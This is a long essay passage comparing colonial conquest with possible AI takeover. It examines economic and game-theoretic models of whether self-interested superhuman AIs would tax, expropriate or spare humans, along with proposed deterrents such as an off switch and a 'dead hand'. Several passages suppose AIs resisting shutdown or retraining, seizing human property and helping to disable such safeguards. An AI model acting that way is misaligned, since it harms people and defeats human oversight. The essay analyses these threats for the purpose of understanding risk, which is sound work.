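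Ethiopia, unlike the Haitian rebels, was a large state with time to prepare. In 1889 the emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy. The Italian text made Ethiopia a protectorate, while the Amharic text only allowed him to use Italy's services in dealing with other governments. Menelik rejected the Italian reading and spent the following years buying rifles, some from Italy itself and many through France, Italy's rival in the region. On 1 March 1896, at Adwa, an Italian army of about 17,000 men, including several thousand Eritrean soldiers, attacked some 100,000 Ethiopians. The Italian side lost about 6,000 dead and some 3,000 prisoners. Ethiopian deaths were probably between 4,000 and 7,000.

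The Italian government fell within days of Menelik's victory, and in October Italy recognized Ethiopia's full independence. Britain and France soon sent missions to make treaties. But in 1906 Britain, France and Italy agreed on their respective interests in Ethiopia without consulting Menelik. In 1935 Italy invaded again, with aircraft and poison gas, and conquered the country within seven months. Menelik's victory had protected Ethiopia for about forty years, until Italy had better weapons and a ruler willing to accept the losses and expense of conquest.

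Winning a battle was often not enough. In January 1879 a Zulu army destroyed a British force at Isandlwana, killing about 1,300 men, roughly a third of them African troops fighting for Britain. Britain sent reinforcements, burned the Zulu capital in July and broke up the kingdom. Italy could have raised another army too, but its public had turned against the war. A conqueror was deterred when continuing to fight would take more than the territory was worth to it, and a single defeat might change that calculation very little.

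### Rivalry among conquerors

Third parties can deter conquest even when the victim cannot. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other. Neither empire wanted the other on its border. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok. The Siamese hoped for British help, but Britain advised them to give in. They surrendered their claims to the land east of the Mekong, most of present-day Laos. Three years later Britain and France agreed not to send troops into Siam's central river basin without each other's consent.

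The 1896 agreement protected the center of the country but gave no comparable protection to its outlying territories. Siam ceded more land to France in 1904 and 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. It had also accepted treaties that kept its import duties low and put resident foreigners under their own consuls' courts. Siamese diplomacy and reform also helped protect Siam, since King Chulalongkorn built a central administration that gave foreigners less excuse to intervene. Still, Britain and France restrained themselves for their own reasons. Siam did not sign the agreement and could not have enforced it.

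In Africa, rivalry among the colonizing powers sped up conquest. Fourteen states, including the United States and the Ottoman Empire, sent delegates to the Berlin Conference of November 1884 to February 1885, but no African government took part. The final agreement opened the Congo basin to the trade of all nations. It also required any power that took new territory on the African coast to notify the others, so that they could object, and to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights. The signatories promised to look after the "native tribes" and improve their condition, a clear example of the civilizing half of Keene's dual order. The American delegate, John Kasson, suggested that claims should rest on the voluntary consent of the inhabitants, but the conference did not adopt his proposal.

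European governments settled most of Africa's colonial borders in separate deals after the Berlin Conference, although people often suppose that the delegates drew them there. The conference's rules still made it easier to divide territory without a war between Europeans, and they rewarded whoever got there first. European agents collected treaties from African rulers largely as evidence against other Europeans. A ruler's consent mattered while a rival power might dispute the claim, and much less once the powers had agreed on a border.

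Britain and France each preferred an independent Siam to a shared frontier, so leaving it alone suited both. In most of Africa, though, they preferred to divide the land and accepted borders between their colonies. A weak country could gain from rivalry if its independence was the easiest settlement for the rivals to reach. If dividing it was easier, their good relations with one another made its position worse.

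### Exceptions and the choice of cases

Conquerors generally held back where they needed people they could not easily force or replace, or where a people could inflict losses that outweighed the gains of conquest. They held back least where settlers wanted land and had other workers, though neither pattern always held.

The Herero of German South West Africa, now Namibia, rose against German rule in January 1904. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, opposed destroying them because the colony needed them as cattle breeders and labourers, much the same argument Yelü Chucai had made. He was right that they were useful, but General Lothar von Trotha, who took over the campaign, did not care. Trotha drove the Herero into the desert and in October ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man, armed or unarmed, found within German territory. Berlin reversed the order two months later, and the army put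 survivors in camps and made them work. Probably more than half the Herero died.

New Zealand is an exception in the other direction. British settlers there wanted land as badly as those in Tasmania, but in 1840 they numbered only about 2,000, among perhaps 80,000 or more Māori, many of whom had muskets. Britain made a treaty with Māori chiefs that year. After the wars of the 1860s, the colonial government confiscated more than a million hectares. Yet it also gave Māori four seats in parliament in 1867, and they still held a substantial part of the North Island at the end of the century. Their numbers and weapons slowed the settlers without stopping them, and secured Māori a place in the new political system.

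It is easy to choose examples like these to suit a conclusion. Haiti and Adwa are famous because they were unusual. Peoples who disappeared early left few records, which makes total destruction look rarer than it was. Peoples whom nobody attacked, because they were too strong or had nothing worth taking, don't appear in histories of conquest, which hides some of the restraint that fear produced. Knowing who survived can also lead us to assume that they must have been useful.

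A fairer test is to compare what Europeans wanted from each part of a whole region, such as Africa. By 1914 Ethiopia and Liberia were the only African states still clearly independent, so leverage seldom saved a government, but it made more difference to who kept the land. In most of British West Africa, Europeans wanted palm oil, groundnuts and cocoa, which African farmers grew. Few settlers came, and Africans kept most of their land under indirect rule. In Algeria, the Kenyan highlands, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa, settlers wanted farms, and governments took much of the best land for them. South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 set aside about 7 per cent of the country for Africans, who made up about two-thirds of the population. White farmers and mine owners there also wanted African labour, which they got partly by leaving Africans too little land to live on.

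## What humans could offer, withhold and threaten

Yelü Chucai persuaded the Mongols to tax northern China because its people made things the Mongols wanted and could not easily make for themselves. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) makes much the same argument about superhuman AI. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants human-owned zinc to make paperclips. He then gradually weakens the humans' position, asking at each step whether the AI would still gain by taking everything.

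### Thompson's four cases

At the start, humans are strong enough to punish the AI. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, humans can ignore the theft or pay to recover the zinc and punish the AI, for instance by capping its electricity. The AI does best from unpunished theft, less well from trade and worst from punished theft, so it will trade if it expects punishment. Humans will punish only if doing so costs them less than the theft did. Thompson accepts that some theft would go unpunished, as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

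Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals, each ruling its own area. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The AI can now strip them of everything or "skim", which means taking little enough that they stay. Let S be what it gets in the period when it strips them, T what it gets per period from skimming, and L what it gets per period after they have left. Skimming brings T for ever, while stripping brings S once and L from then on. With δ again as the weight on the future, the AI skims if

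δ(S − L) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 40 and L is 10, it skims when δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. It never pays for the zinc, because skimming is worth more to it than trade.

In the third case people have nowhere to go, either because one AI dominates or because several collude. The same inequality applies, but L is now small because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. Thompson says that such an AI has an "encompassing interest" in human output, a term from the economist Mancur Olson, and would tax people but leave them enough to keep working. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He thinks it might commit to a fixed tax so that people invest more.

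The same reasoning covers slavery. Thompson argues that a patient AI would feed, educate and give medical care to its slaves if that raised their output over time. But if cheap robots could replace the slaves, the AI would have as little reason to keep them alive as the planters of Saint-Domingue had.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Thompson adapts a model that the economist Peter Leeson built to explain trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Humans move first and produce only enough zinc for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay for it before humans produce it. It will do so if β ≥ I/E, where E is the value of the zinc, I is what the AI would gain by ignoring humans, and β is the weight it gives to the later stage of the deal. If the zinc is worth 50 and ignoring humans is worth 40, β must be at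 least 0.8.

The payoffs in Thompson's model do not fit Thompson's description of human welfare as getting worse from case to case. Humans who sell on credit, in the last case, get the full benefit of trade, whereas humans under a taxing AI only lose less than they might have. The sellers do better because their case assumes that they can refuse to work and that the AI cannot force them. An AI that could compel labour, as colonial governments often did, would not need to pay in advance.

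### When human output is not worth having

Thompson concludes that unrestrained theft requires that humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI is impatient. But once punishment is impossible, the other protections depend on the AI getting more from living off human production than from running the same mines, land and power stations itself. In the inequality, this means T is larger than L. The table uses invented numbers, keeping S at 100 and T at 40 while raising L, as would happen if robots could take over more of the work.

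| What the AI gets per period after stripping people, L | Lowest δ at which it taxes instead |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | none |

Once an AI can get as much without people as it can by taxing them, it will take everything they have, even if it is very patient. Leaving would not help people, because a rival AI with no use for human work has no reason to take in refugees, and they cannot bring farmland or ore with them. Trading on credit fails too, because an AI that can mine its own zinc gains nothing by paying people for it in advance. The British in Tasmania similarly did not need Aboriginal people's labour, since they had convicts to work the land.

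Thompson discusses an AI that needs nothing from humans and expects it to have little reason to steal, though it might do great damage, for example through pollution. People could then bribe it to stop, and the worse the damage, the more reason they would have to find the money. But a bribe has to be something the AI wants, and the damage doesn't give people any such thing to offer.

### Trade backed by contracts

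In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) also hope that trade will keep the peace, but they assume that humans and AIs are more evenly matched. They consider AIs of roughly human ability, give or take a wide margin, whose goals partly conflict with people's. Under present law, such a system belongs to the company that made it. The company gains by shutting down or retraining a system with the wrong goals, the system has reason to resist, and the state would back the company.

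Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other does, so both attack.

A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could make whichever side cheated pay. If each exchange is worth only 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, each side would gain more from trading than from attacking after 1,667 exchanges.

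This calculation gives future exchanges the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but that is true only if the discount is tiny. If δ is the discount factor per exchange, an endless series of exchanges worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1−δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 the whole series is worth 3,000, and no number of exchanges will make up the difference. If humans and AIs traded thousands of times a day, δ could well be high enough. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do best to attack, which is why Salib and Goldstein want the law to signal peaceful intentions early.

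Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases people were trading with other people, and neither side could replace the other's work by building more machines. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if humans had nothing to offer. Like Thompson, they reply that comparative advantage could keep human work valuable even if AIs were better at everything.

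### What comparative advantage guarantees

A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do to complete it. Suppose an hour on an AI's chips can produce either 100 units of research or 10 repairs to its machines, and an hour of human work can produce either 0.1 units of research or one repair. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of research for each repair, while a human gives up only 0.1. Any wage between 0.1 and 10 units of research per repair leaves both better off.

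Now suppose that the AI's robots improve until an hour on its chips produces 500 repairs.

| In units of research | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most the AI would pay for an hour of human repair work | 10 | 0.2 |
| What the human gives up by doing it | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cost of keeping the human alive per hour worked | 1 | 1 |

The human still has a comparative advantage in repairs, and a wage of 0.15 would benefit both sides, but it would cover less than a sixth of what the human needs to live. Salib and Goldstein write that trade generally becomes more valuable as the AI becomes more capable. This holds if the AI gets better at research, since its time is then worth more. If it gets better at the work it was hiring humans to do, trade becomes less valuable.

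An AI can gain more by seizing a human's resources than by trading with the human, even when trade would benefit it. Suppose the AI could use the land and energy that keep the human alive to produce one unit of research per hour. Before the robots improved, the human's hourly work was worth up to 10 units to the AI, so it had reason to keep the human alive. Afterwards, that work is worth only 0.2 units, less than the AI could produce with the land and energy. Comparative advantage shows that two parties gain by dividing up the work, but not that either gains from the other's continued existence.

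Salib and Goldstein recognize this problem and argue that the outcome depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of chips, it can hire people cheaply, because they don't need chips to live and it can pay them in food and energy. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for what it needs most, and it has an incentive to let them "starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable AI might end an energy shortage by developing fusion power. However, factories can also end a chip shortage, and because every new chip needs electricity, this could leave the AI short of energy.

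Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* develops this worry with a standard model of production. Output is A·LᵃKᵇWᶜ, where L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land, A is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. AIs that can do any job count as labour, and people can build more of them and more capital, but not more land. If a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, multiplying labour and capital by 1,000 cuts wages roughly in half, unless technology improves enough to make up for it.

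Matthew Barnett expects technology to keep pace for a time but eventually to run into physical limits. In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the resulting shortage of labor pushes wages back up. AI workers remove that floor because they can keep working for wages too low to feed a person. In January 2025 Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These are his personal estimates, not results from the economic model.

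People can keep their jobs while their wages fall. In a model of firms in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), all fourteen human workers stay employed when AI arrives, but specialists' wages drop from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that AIs would have limited time, just as skilled people do, so hiring less skilled workers would still be worthwhile. That may be true, but demand for those workers could still shrink, as demand for horses did after the car. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as people want or pay above any particular level.

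Small frictions could also end trade when the gains are slim. Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggested that explaining a task to a person might take an AI more effort than doing it. Salib agreed that this could happen, and that a large enough surplus of workers could push wages almost to zero.

People with low wages could still live well if they owned land or shares, and AIs competing for land would make its owners rich. But these owners would depend on AIs respecting their property even though the AIs had little use for their work, so trade would no longer explain the AIs' restraint.

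### Resistance

Conquerors sometimes gave up countries that took more effort to hold than they were worth, and people might make themselves similarly hard for an AI to control. There are more than eight billion people, and many live near the power lines, cables and water pipes that data centres need. An AI that took their property would have to guard this infrastructure against people with little left to lose.

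Salib and Goldstein illustrate the point with a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original total from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more. If the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1 per cent, it could expect about 98 per cent from fighting. It would then prefer peace only if humans kept no more than about 2 per cent. In a far richer world, that share might be worth more than what people own today. The bargain would not stop the AI from demanding the rest once its chances improved further.

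Better defence would reduce what an insurgency could achieve. An AI could bury its cables, spread its backups around the world and use cheap drones to watch for saboteurs. It has no soldiers to fall ill and may have no public to turn against the war, unlike the French in Saint-Domingue or the Italians in Ethiopia. The human advantage in numbers might not last either. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs with merely human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources. Insurgents often survive because the occupier wants a living population to tax or govern, and an AI with no use for people would lack that reason to limit the killing.

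Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI could ignore human resistance only if it were extremely powerful. Its weapons would have to be cheap, leave resources intact and work before people could destroy what they own. They propose an emergency off switch so that resistance would remain a threat to the AI, and the switch would not have to be reliable. If it had a one in ten chance of destroying the AI, attacking would be worthwhile only if the AI stood to gain more than a ninth of what it already had. The switch would therefore deter a rich AI more than one with nothing to lose.

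They also suggest a "dead hand", a system that would wreck the production of advanced AI chips after a takeover. In Thompson's first case, humans punish only if it is worth their while. The dead hand avoids this weakness because it would act without anyone having to decide. It would also harm AIs that had taken no part in the attack, which would give them reason to stop the attacker but also to help disable the system beforehand.

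### What AI still needs people for

At the end of 2026, AI systems cannot keep running without people. People build the data centres, connect them to the grid, replace failed parts, and run most of the mines, ports and power stations that supply them. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, with machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Robots do part of this work, but no AI system controls the whole chain.

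The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone before it could support itself would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. Even with robot hands as good as human ones, the AI would still have to learn the work. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than an AI lying about its goals.

Dependence on human workers is a good reason for an AI not to kill everyone soon, but a weaker reason to leave people free or let them keep their property. An AI that needed a million technicians might guard them closely and neglect everyone else, much as South African mine owners wanted Africans to work for them but not to own land. The AI might also be able to end its dependence just by waiting, because companies have their own reasons to automate mines and factories.

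Salib told Filan that if both sides could see roughly when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would expect a fight at that point and have reason to start it now. He thought peace required both sides to believe that trade might go on indefinitely. Filan pointed out that this seemed to be a reason not to find out whether it would.

People could try to use their leverage while they have it. Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs rights before they become dangerous, when doing so is a sacrifice for humans and therefore a believable sign of good faith. In return, AIs would have to report how they use computing power and could not improve themselves without human oversight. The law could also keep AIs from improving at some jobs that humans still do best, though this would slow economic growth. The scheme could backfire if an AI used its property to become strong enough to ignore the rules. Salib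 and Goldstein think this is less likely than the conflict that rights would prevent, but their model favors any alternative to withholding rights because it assumes that an AI of middling power without them is almost certain to attack.

Promises that an AI makes because it needs people may not outlast that need, just as Britain's arrangement with the Indian princes ended with British rule. People would do better to use their leverage to influence things that don't depend on the AI's continued need, such as how developers train the next systems and what goals those systems develop.

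### Whether rival AIs would bid for human support

Thompson's rival AIs attract people by taking less from them, because people bring zinc production with them. Even if people produced little that the AIs wanted, rivals might still want their help against each other. Suppose two AIs, each with a strength of 100, are fighting over a prize worth 1,000, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. Humans would add 10 to whichever side they joined. Having humans as allies rather than enemies would raise an AI's chance from 47.6 to 52.4 per cent, so it would pay up to about 48 for their support. If humans added only 0.1, their support would be worth about 0.5. Either AI might get more by robbing humans, and the two could avoid even that small payment by agreeing to leave humans out of the fight.

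Humans might have more to offer through their positions of authority than through their strength. Governments issue licences, courts decide who owns what, and armies take orders from people. AIs working for rival companies could compete for the support of these institutions long after human labour had lost its value. That support would be valuable only while banks, officials and soldiers acted on human decisions, and AIs may come to do much of that work. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* suggests that an AI about as powerful as humans might make deals with them, while a much stronger one might try to take control.

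Two AIs might leave humans in control of territory between them as a buffer, as Britain and France left Siam independent between their colonies. But if the AIs could easily monitor a shared border and trust each other to respect it, they would have little need for a buffer and could divide the land, as European powers did in most of Africa.

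## Whether taking from humans would make AI systems fear one another

In "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson compared humans living among robots to pensioners who move abroad. Such pensioners have little to offer their new country besides their savings, which they could not defend by force. They are usually safe anyway, because the police and courts that protect local people's property also protect theirs. If humans end up with no leverage, this shared legal protection may be the best reason left to expect self-interested AIs to leave them alone.

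Hanson asked his students what kind of robots they would want, and most wanted weak ones that would stay below people in status. Experts at a workshop around the same time would accept powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson disagreed with both groups. He argued that people choosing a country to live in look for a place to prosper without fear of robbery, rather than studying surveys of its people's values. People choosing a country to retire to still care about robbery, though they may not care whether anybody there would hire them. Hanson thought that once robots were vastly more capable than humans, humans would be in the retirees' position and live on what they owned.

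Hanson thought humans' safety depended on robots applying the same law to humans as to themselves, because robots could not then weaken the protection of humans without weakening their own. Keene's dual order, in which Europeans had one law for each other and another for their colonies, shows what can happen without a shared law. Hanson explained why humans should want a single law, but not why robots would keep one after humans had stopped mattering to them.

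Even a single law for AIs and humans might not be enough to protect humans. Suppose AIs live on wages and humans live on rent from land. A tax that took all the rent, whoever owned the land, would apply the same rule to everyone, but it would ruin the humans and leave the AIs their wages. The humans would have to hope that enough AIs owned land and opposed the tax.

### The precedent argument

According to the precedent argument, AIs would spare human property because taking it would make each AI fear being next. This would give them a reason to keep the single law that Hanson wanted. Assadi has set out the argument at length as part of a case for giving AIs property rights. Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have such rights, but they count on AIs wanting human labour, while Assadi allows for humans who do no work and live off their land and shares. The argument has four premises:

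1. AIs with different goals need secure property among themselves.
2. Taking everything from one class of owners makes the other owners less secure.
3. Each AI expects newer ones to outclass it one day, leaving it as useless as humans.
4. AIs cannot cheaply draw a line that separates humans from the next victims.

Assadi cites Russia between 1918 and 1921 as evidence that property needs to be secure. Under a policy called War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and suppressed private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent. War caused part of this collapse, but Lenin thought the policy harmful enough to abandon it in 1921.

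When the Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it, the peasants grew less. War Communism is therefore good evidence that an economy needs secure property for its producers, but weaker evidence that it needs secure property for owners who produce nothing. Russia's landlords are a closer parallel. In 1917 and 1918, peasants divided up the landlords' estates with the new government's approval. The government then took the peasants' grain and, from 1929, their land as well, but the danger of this had not stopped the peasants from taking the estates.

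Assadi's other main example is a hypothetical in which 49 states rob Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because robbing one state would destroy trust in property everywhere. People would fear that their own state was next and would stop working and investing, so there would be less to buy with the loot.

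Filan objected that other Americans can easily imagine themselves in the Alaskans' place. An AI might see much less resemblance between itself and a human who produces nothing.

### What other AIs would infer from a robbery

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI could rob humans and still respect other AIs' property without inconsistency. They compare this to a farmer who takes eggs from a hen without alarming the neighbours. They argue that other AIs would understand the distinction, especially if they could inspect one another's minds.

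Unlike hens, humans hold deeds, shares and bank accounts. AIs that owned property under the same laws would see a rival break those laws, and how much this alarmed them would depend on what they already expected of one another. Suppose each AI thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a given rival is a general thief, which would rob anyone it safely could. The other 95 per cent of rivals never rob AIs, but a fraction x of them would rob humans. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, an AI that sees a rival rob humans should now think it a general thief with probability

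0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95x)

| Share of AI-respecting rivals that would rob humans, x | Chance that a rival seen robbing humans is a general thief |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 84% |

Taking a hen's eggs reveals little about the keeper, because practically everyone who keeps hens does it. But if nearly all AIs respected human property, robbing humans would be a serious warning sign to other AIs. Fear of being next can therefore preserve, but not create, a custom of respecting human property. The custom could also decay if AIs came to expect that most of their rivals would rob humans given the chance. They would then learn little from a robbery, and the deterrent would fade even though no AI's goals had changed.

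Assadi calls the security of property a focal point, meaning an arrangement people keep to because they expect everyone else to. AIs start out in a world where the law protects human owners, which favours the lower rows of the table. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would all much prefer to move to a different arrangement, and compare human ownership to a city that legally belongs to mice. The city's human residents are supposed to obey decisions the mice make by running across a board. Nobody can say when the residents will stop obeying, but it is safe to guess that the mice will not be in charge for long.

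A similar dispute arose among readers of *The Problem*, a 2025 post from Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One reader, Roko Mijic, accepted that AIs might set up a property system that excluded humans, much as people exclude farm animals. But he thought it would be very hard to reach such a system from the present one by small steps, and that a new system would probably include as many owners as possible so that more owners would adopt it.

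Another reader replied that white Americans had kept Black people in slavery for generations while their own property stayed secure. On this view, a group can safely rob outsiders if it has enough force and a marker that lets its members act together without turning on one another. To this reader, the difference between humans and AIs looked like such a marker. Mijic answered that alliances are less predictable, since white Germans fought white Englishmen and each side looked for allies among distant foreigners.

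Rivalry among white people did sometimes help the enslaved. In 1775 Virginia's royal governor, Lord Dunmore, offered freedom to people enslaved by rebels if they could fight for Britain. But they had leverage because he wanted soldiers, and the precedent argument is supposed to work without leverage.

Virginia's earlier history also counts against the idea that exclusion by small steps is very hard. Anthony Johnson, an African who arrived there as a captive in 1621, gained his freedom, acquired 250 acres and won a case in a county court in the 1650s. After he died, a jury decided in 1670 that he had been an alien because he was Black, and that the colony could therefore take land he had held. A 1705 law ordered parish officials to seize enslaved people's livestock and sell it to benefit the poor. These measures did not make white Virginians' property less secure.

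Assadi also borrows from Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for confessing that he did not speak out when the Nazis came for other people. Niemöller at first supported Hitler, but turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. His case shows that persecution can spread further than its early supporters expect. But Germany's Jews had been full citizens for two generations when the Nazis began to rob them, and most other Germans kept their property. Many bought Jewish shops and homes cheaply. Assadi attributes the Holocaust to irrational ideology and distinguishes it from the usual worry about AI, but it is still relevant to how onlookers respond. Most onlookers in Germany did not conclude that all property was unsafe.

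The same question comes up in ordinary politics, where people warn that a law to take billionaires' property will later be used on everyone else. Eli Tyre, who has worked for several organizations concerned with AI risk, does not think this is particularly true in the medium term.

### Whether AIs would expect to be next

Filan suggested that AIs could take only from owners who produced nothing and leave alone anyone who still produced something, however little. Assadi replied that an AI that is useful now will probably become useless later while still owning its savings, so it would not want a rule that let others rob anyone who had stopped working.

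Some AIs might never become obsolete, because they could keep upgrading themselves or because technology had reached its limits. Assadi thought that if AIs could keep upgrading, humans might be able to too. The best AIs might also depend on weaker ones. Suppose the best AIs do 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent and humans do none. If the best AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher pay. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could instead kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first.

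An AI may also have less need than a person to keep its property into old age. People usually save because they want to spend the money themselves. An AI that wants paperclips only needs somebody to go on making them, so before becoming obsolete it could hand its property to a newer AI with the same goal. It would have to find a successor it could trust, which might be as hard for AIs as it is for people.

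Even a slight fear of being next could protect humans if they owned little. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all property, and the AIs could take it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth would grow by a factor of 1/(1−h). If the robbery also added a chance q that an AI would later lose everything, it would gain on average only if

(1−q)/(1−h) > 1, which means q < h

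If humans owned 1 per cent of everything, any added risk above 1 per cent would make robbing them a bad bet, but if they owned 90 per cent, the added risk would have to be above 90 per cent. The precedent argument is therefore weakest when AIs first become able to take everything but still own very little. Yudkowsky and Soares have a case like this in mind when they write that AIs would have to imagine that primates control almost everything on Earth. Assadi's proposal would help, because AIs that could earn wages and own property would have more to lose.

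Owners can keep their wealth while their importance declines. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* notes that many aristocrats prospered during the industrial revolution even as their class lost its dominance, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Humans could similarly own a shrinking share of a much richer world and still be better off than today. But the House of Lords could veto legislation until 1911, so Britain's landowners did not depend on the manufacturers' restraint alone.

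### Where else AIs could draw the line

Assadi considers three arrangements that could replace the present one. In the first, a single AI owns everything. The precedent argument fails here because an AI that had outgrown everyone else would have nobody to alarm. It might get that far ahead through a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. In the model Assadi uses, this depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Improvement speeds up if r is above 1 and fizzles out if r is below 1.

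Assadi thought it about as likely as not that r had been above 1 in recent years, but expected it to be lower if AIs had a fixed stock of chips and had to produce all their own data. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent. Assadi separately told Filan that the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery was also 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and maybe twice as high if they did not. Much of the remaining risk came from the possibility that one AI, or a tightly coordinated group, would leave everyone else behind.

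The second arrangement protects only those who are superhumanly good at working together. Assadi doubts that AIs would adopt it, because organizations of very different sophistication coexist today. Amazon relies on contracts and software that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, but it does not take his ice cream. However, a government has authority over both, and the ice cream seller can vote. Superhuman AIs might run the courts and police as well as the companies.

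In the third arrangement, only AIs have property rights. Assadi observes that most natural divisions between groups do not lead to war, and expects mixed alliances of humans and AIs if they have worked in the same organizations for years. Assadi thinks denying AIs rights would make a split between AIs and humans more likely, because it would give AIs a shared grievance.

The difference between a human body and a computer program is clearer than race, which American legislatures had to define by ancestry. A clear line makes it easier for AIs to promise one another that they will take only from humans. The promise would cover an obsolete AI, but that AI might not believe it if it thought the others had robbed humans because humans were useless.

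### Land titles after conquest

Taking everything from one class of owners does not always make the rest insecure. The conquest of North America had nearly the opposite effect on settlers' confidence in their own land, and the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) shows why.

In 1773 and 1775 the Illinois and Piankeshaw peoples sold large tracts near the Ohio and Mississippi rivers to two groups of white investors, who paid money and goods worth at least $24,000 for the first purchase and $31,000 for the second. William McIntosh later got some of the land from the United States, and people who claimed it under the Piankeshaw sale sued to remove him. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for McIntosh. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the European nation that "discovered" a territory acquired title to it, while the people who lived there kept only a right of occupancy.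 Only the discovering nation or its successor could end that right, by purchase or conquest. American courts would therefore not recognize a title that a private buyer had bought directly from Native people.

Marshall based his reasoning partly on the settlers' titles. English kings had granted most of the eastern colonies while Native people still lived on the land, and almost every title there depended on those grants. Treating the earlier inhabitants as full owners would have made the settlers' titles doubtful. Marshall wrote that when most of a community's property depends on such a claim, the claim becomes law and "cannot be questioned". Ditmer notes that Marshall himself had vast landholdings that a different decision would have hurt.

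The same doctrine protected Europeans from one another. In 1763 Britain and France agreed on a boundary along the Mississippi, though Native people occupied much of the land on both sides. Marshall wrote that if Britain had then tried to buy land from Native people west of the river, France would have treated this as an invasion. The doctrine thus kept European claims separate while ignoring Native ownership. The University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh* reports that Marshall's decision is still good law and that courts regularly cite it.

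Some white investors did lose property along with the Native owners, because the land they had paid for came from sellers whose title failed. Assadi similarly told Filan that even an AI with no fear for itself might worry about the owners it trades with. AIs that had bought from humans, or owned companies jointly with them, would have reason to defend human titles. In 1823, though, most settlers held their land through government grants and benefited from the ruling. The ruling also helped bring order to a market that had suffered from speculation and fraud when private buyers dealt directly with Native sellers, as Little describes in *Order, Economy, and Legality*.

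Marshall knew the case for restraint, and wrote that a conqueror who needlessly oppressed the conquered would risk "injury to his fame and hazard to his power". He thought it both wise and humane to let the conquered keep their property where the two peoples could mix. But he considered Native Americans too warlike to absorb or govern, so he said the usual rule could not apply to them. This let him uphold the taking of Native land without suggesting that other people's property was at risk.

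### Cherokee removal

Assadi regards the removal of the Cherokees as a damaging mistake. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native peoples to take up more intensive farming so that they could live on perhaps a tenth of their land. Under his plan, the government would press them to give up the rest in return for tools and training, and then respect their borders. The Cherokees did take up modern farming, and by the late 1820s they had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper. Andrew Jackson abandoned Jefferson's approach, which Assadi blames on Jackson's racism and the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land.

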